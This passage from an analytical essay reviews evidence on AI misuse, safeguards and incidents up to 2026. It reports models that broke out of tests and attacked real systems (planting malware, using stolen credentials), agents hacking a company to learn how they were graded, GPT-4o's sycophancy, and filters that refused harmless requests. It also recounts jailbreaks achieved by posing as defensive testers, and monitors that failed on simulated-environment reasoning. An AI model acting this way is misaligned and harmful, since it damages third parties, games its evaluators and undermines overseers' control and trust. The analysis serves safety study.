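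Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the team pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that a language model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users, but its results are consistent with either a moderate benefit or none.

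Tests on computer-based biology tasks gave a different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. Novices with models often came close to experts' scores or beat them, and the models' safeguards didn't prevent this.

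The trials suggest that a lack of information wasn't the main obstacle to laboratory work in mid-2025, but was a real obstacle to the parts of the work done on a computer, so they only partly support the sceptics. The trials also used novices, while the essay's determined adversary might employ trained biologists, who are better at asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers. And models have improved since the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which AI agents did better than the median expert at several tasks, including evading the screening of DNA orders, a downstream defence that Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on.

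Estimates of how much the danger would grow if novices became more successful are largely guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which language models made novices five times as successful. They thought that if the trial found this, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

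### What legitimate users pay

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that automatically sent riskier questions to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic also said that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

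That is roughly Narayanan and Kapoor's context argument, made by a company with strong commercial reasons to avoid it. The near-total block is also close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

There were enough false alarms to annoy people. *It blocked us at 'hello'* (Claburn, 2026) describes the model refusing customers' harmless questions, although Anthropic had said that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the safeguards made it refuse some test questions or pass them to the weaker model. Anthropic had also hidden from users a separate restriction on requests about developing advanced language models. It apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible.

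In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and reported that it now diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. People could again ask about symptoms, lab results and biology homework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

The next version kept that rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, life sciences research questions still go to its Opus models, while vetted professionals can apply to use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The company had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme but was limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, so biologists elsewhere with honest intentions and good credentials still could not use it.

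Rerouting flagged questions to a weaker model softens the choice between helping everyone and refusing everyone. A student whose question triggers the filter still gets an answer from a good, if weaker, model, so a company can tolerate more false alarms. The weaker model might also help an attacker a little, but presumably less than the stronger one would.

The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused only 0.05% of queries, which is lower than the figure for Fable 5's launch, but the launch figure counts sessions rather than queries. Filtering had also become harder. A filter can recognise a request for a weapon fairly precisely, but once a model can do research-level biology, much of what its maker worries about is also what drug developers want from it. Anthropic says it checked that the narrower filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but its August announcement gives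 no figure for how many get through.

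## What recorded misuse and accidents show

Anthropic's tests can't show who tries to misuse its models in practice, or what those people do when a filter stops them. The public record of this comes mostly from AI companies and government security agencies. The companies can see what people type into their models, but often not what happens to the victims. The agencies hear from victims, who seldom know which model the attacker used.

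### States and criminals that used Claude

The 2023 essay used a government looking for software flaws as its example of an adversary that doesn't need a commercial chatbot. But in November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group using one, Claude, based on the company's own investigation. According to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests.

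An honest tester would have typed much the same prompts, so the case illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's context argument. Refusals failed against a state, as they predicted. They also argued that nothing a company does to its own model affects a government that can train another. China has many capable models, yet the group chose an American product whose owner could watch it, and nobody outside the group knows why. Claude may have been better at the job or just more convenient. Either way, the choice exposed the group to Anthropic's monitoring. Outsiders could check little of this, because Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would let other investigators look for the same intruder.

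Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does include such traces. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by users ranging from suspected state groups and spyware vendors to lone criminals. One actor, apparently a Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

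That is a problem for the essay's alternative to alignment. Narayanan and his co-authors wanted defenders to detect attacks at their targets, and much of that work consists of recognising known tools. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade such detection faster than defenders can update it.

The criminal cases in the report also show problems with the other remedies. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, stole codes that gave their victims' software access to paid AI services. They used one of these codes for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have passed because the account was in a victim's name. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he was also extorting. A model that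 processed only the search for a flaw couldn't have distinguished a user seeking a reward from one planning extortion.

Anthropic also concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. If so, the essay's division between casual and determined adversaries is becoming less useful. The teenager in the essay wouldn't install and modify an open model himself, but an AI agent may soon do that for him.

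Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another on its answers. It partly credits the models' safeguards for the absence of other cases. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

The company also chose these cases because they were unusual. In an earlier study, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, about two-thirds of which had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware (summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 2026). These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, and attackers who care most about secrecy have good reason to use open models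 instead. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June 2026 that the most capable states will probably adapt or build their own models, while most other groups will rely on commercial or open tools. The essay makes a similar prediction.

### Cheap models and old weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learns of some attacks that the companies miss, because organisations report attacks to it whichever model the attacker used. On 24 November 2026 it announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency said attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks, originally built for legitimate security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These tools gave the attackers no new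 abilities, and the weaknesses they exploited were old. In the agency's view, AI isn't making established security practices obsolete, but it leaves organisations that neglect the basics with less margin for error.

Most of this supports the essay. Many of the attackers were evidently using models not covered by any company's safeguards, their work didn't need the best model available, and the weaknesses they exploited were in the victims' systems. The resellers are a partial exception, because they sell access to models that still run on a provider's servers, where monitoring might catch the attack. How strongly the statement supports the essay therefore depends on how many of the attacks used open models and how many used resold access.

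The age of the weaknesses is little comfort, since the victims evidently hadn't fixed them. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point earlier that month. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he attributes the danger to vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale. Another NCSC official had warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that observers had not yet seen attacks rise to match the record rate of software patches at that time, but that rise had come two months later.

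The finding that attackers had gained no new abilities may not last either. The NCSC followed it in December with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The June 2026 order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government treated a jailbreak much more seriously than the essay recommends. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive security work.

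The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic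 tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

Officials have described their evidence only in general terms. In testimony to Congress reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the decision rested on the department's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He wouldn't confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, and he said the rules didn't require them to.

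In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, pointed out another conflict between accounts. Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, while David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, said the company had refused to fix the problem. No public information showed who was right.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its parameters. The department had also justified a restriction on all foreigners with a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China.

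The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and wrote in a letter that its talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after a further evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in routine programming. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

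If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing he couldn't get from another model, so its marginal risk was close to zero. More than 80 security specialists made roughly this objection to the order at the time, and added that it took tools away from defenders. But the government may have been worried about what the next jailbreak would unlock. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and only safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users. A jailbreak that unlocked them all would have added a real risk, although no one had found one by the end of June. The essay's argument is of little use here, because it depends on a determined adversary being able to get a good enough model elsewhere.

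### Accidents in conversation

The claim that alignment protects people from accidental harm began to look too confident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI said it could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores in formal evaluations were good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

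Alignment training helped cause this accident, because people often rate flattering answers highly. It affected ordinary people asking ordinary questions, the group the essay thought alignment served best. The improvement on GPT-3's toxic text, which is what the essay meant by "largely solved", still stands. OpenAI could respond quickly because so many users noticed the problem, but they might not have noticed a milder version.

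### Models that broke out of tests

By 2026, models could do harm through their actions as well as their words. Over the summer, according to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open.

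In the most serious case, Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to mistake their targets for part of the exercise. By September it had revised that view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, which saw the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to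 recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and a reckless determination to finish the task.

The other two models studied in depth did somewhat better. An internal research model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, but it continued attacking in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised.

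This is an unusually direct test of model alignment. Anthropic had left off the filters that protect its released models, as is normal in such tests, and the isolation had failed, so the victims' main protection was the model's own training, which wasn't enough. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The 2023 essay also expressed doubt that a technical fix would be enough for agents, so the incidents contradict its title more than its argument.

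Safeguards against intentional misuse can also prevent accidents. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, which exist mainly to stop malicious users, would have blocked the three accidental incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

Anthropic found all four incidents by searching its own records. Its first search, which it described in July, covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the suspicious ones, and found nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

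OpenAI had announced its own incident on 21 July. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (Klonick, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped an internal test and reached the internet. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards, so a model's resistance to malicious users is evidently a poor predictor of how it will behave when it pursues a task by itself.

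Klonick argues that AI going rogue is not the real lesson, and that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. She may be right about the hype, but agents that break into another company to study how they are graded are not doing what their developer wanted.

### Control before alignment

In an essay published on 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists, who mostly blame the incidents on companies' poor precautions, and the AI safety community. They end by reassessing the view they set out in 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining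 weak in others.

Kapoor and Narayanan think their expectation of gradual, visible trouble has held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and people reacted fiercely even to fairly small harms. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still prioritise control, meaning security measures that limit and monitor an agent, over further alignment work, because they think companies have neglected existing control methods and that extra investment in control would achieve more.

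They say the AI safety community has largely treated the same incidents as a crisis for alignment. On this view, agents will become harder to align because they will learn to reason covertly, and incidents will become more common and more damaging. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents but adds that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

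Isolation also isn't always an option, because many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

Some forms of control also depend on alignment. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

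Alignment work may also be helping. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic tentatively credits changes in training for a decline in biased reasoning. But a 30% failure rate is still a good reason to fix the isolation first, so Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities seem right for now. Their expectation that problems will become visible early is less well supported. The Claude models never tried to conceal what they had done, yet Anthropic didn't find one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August.
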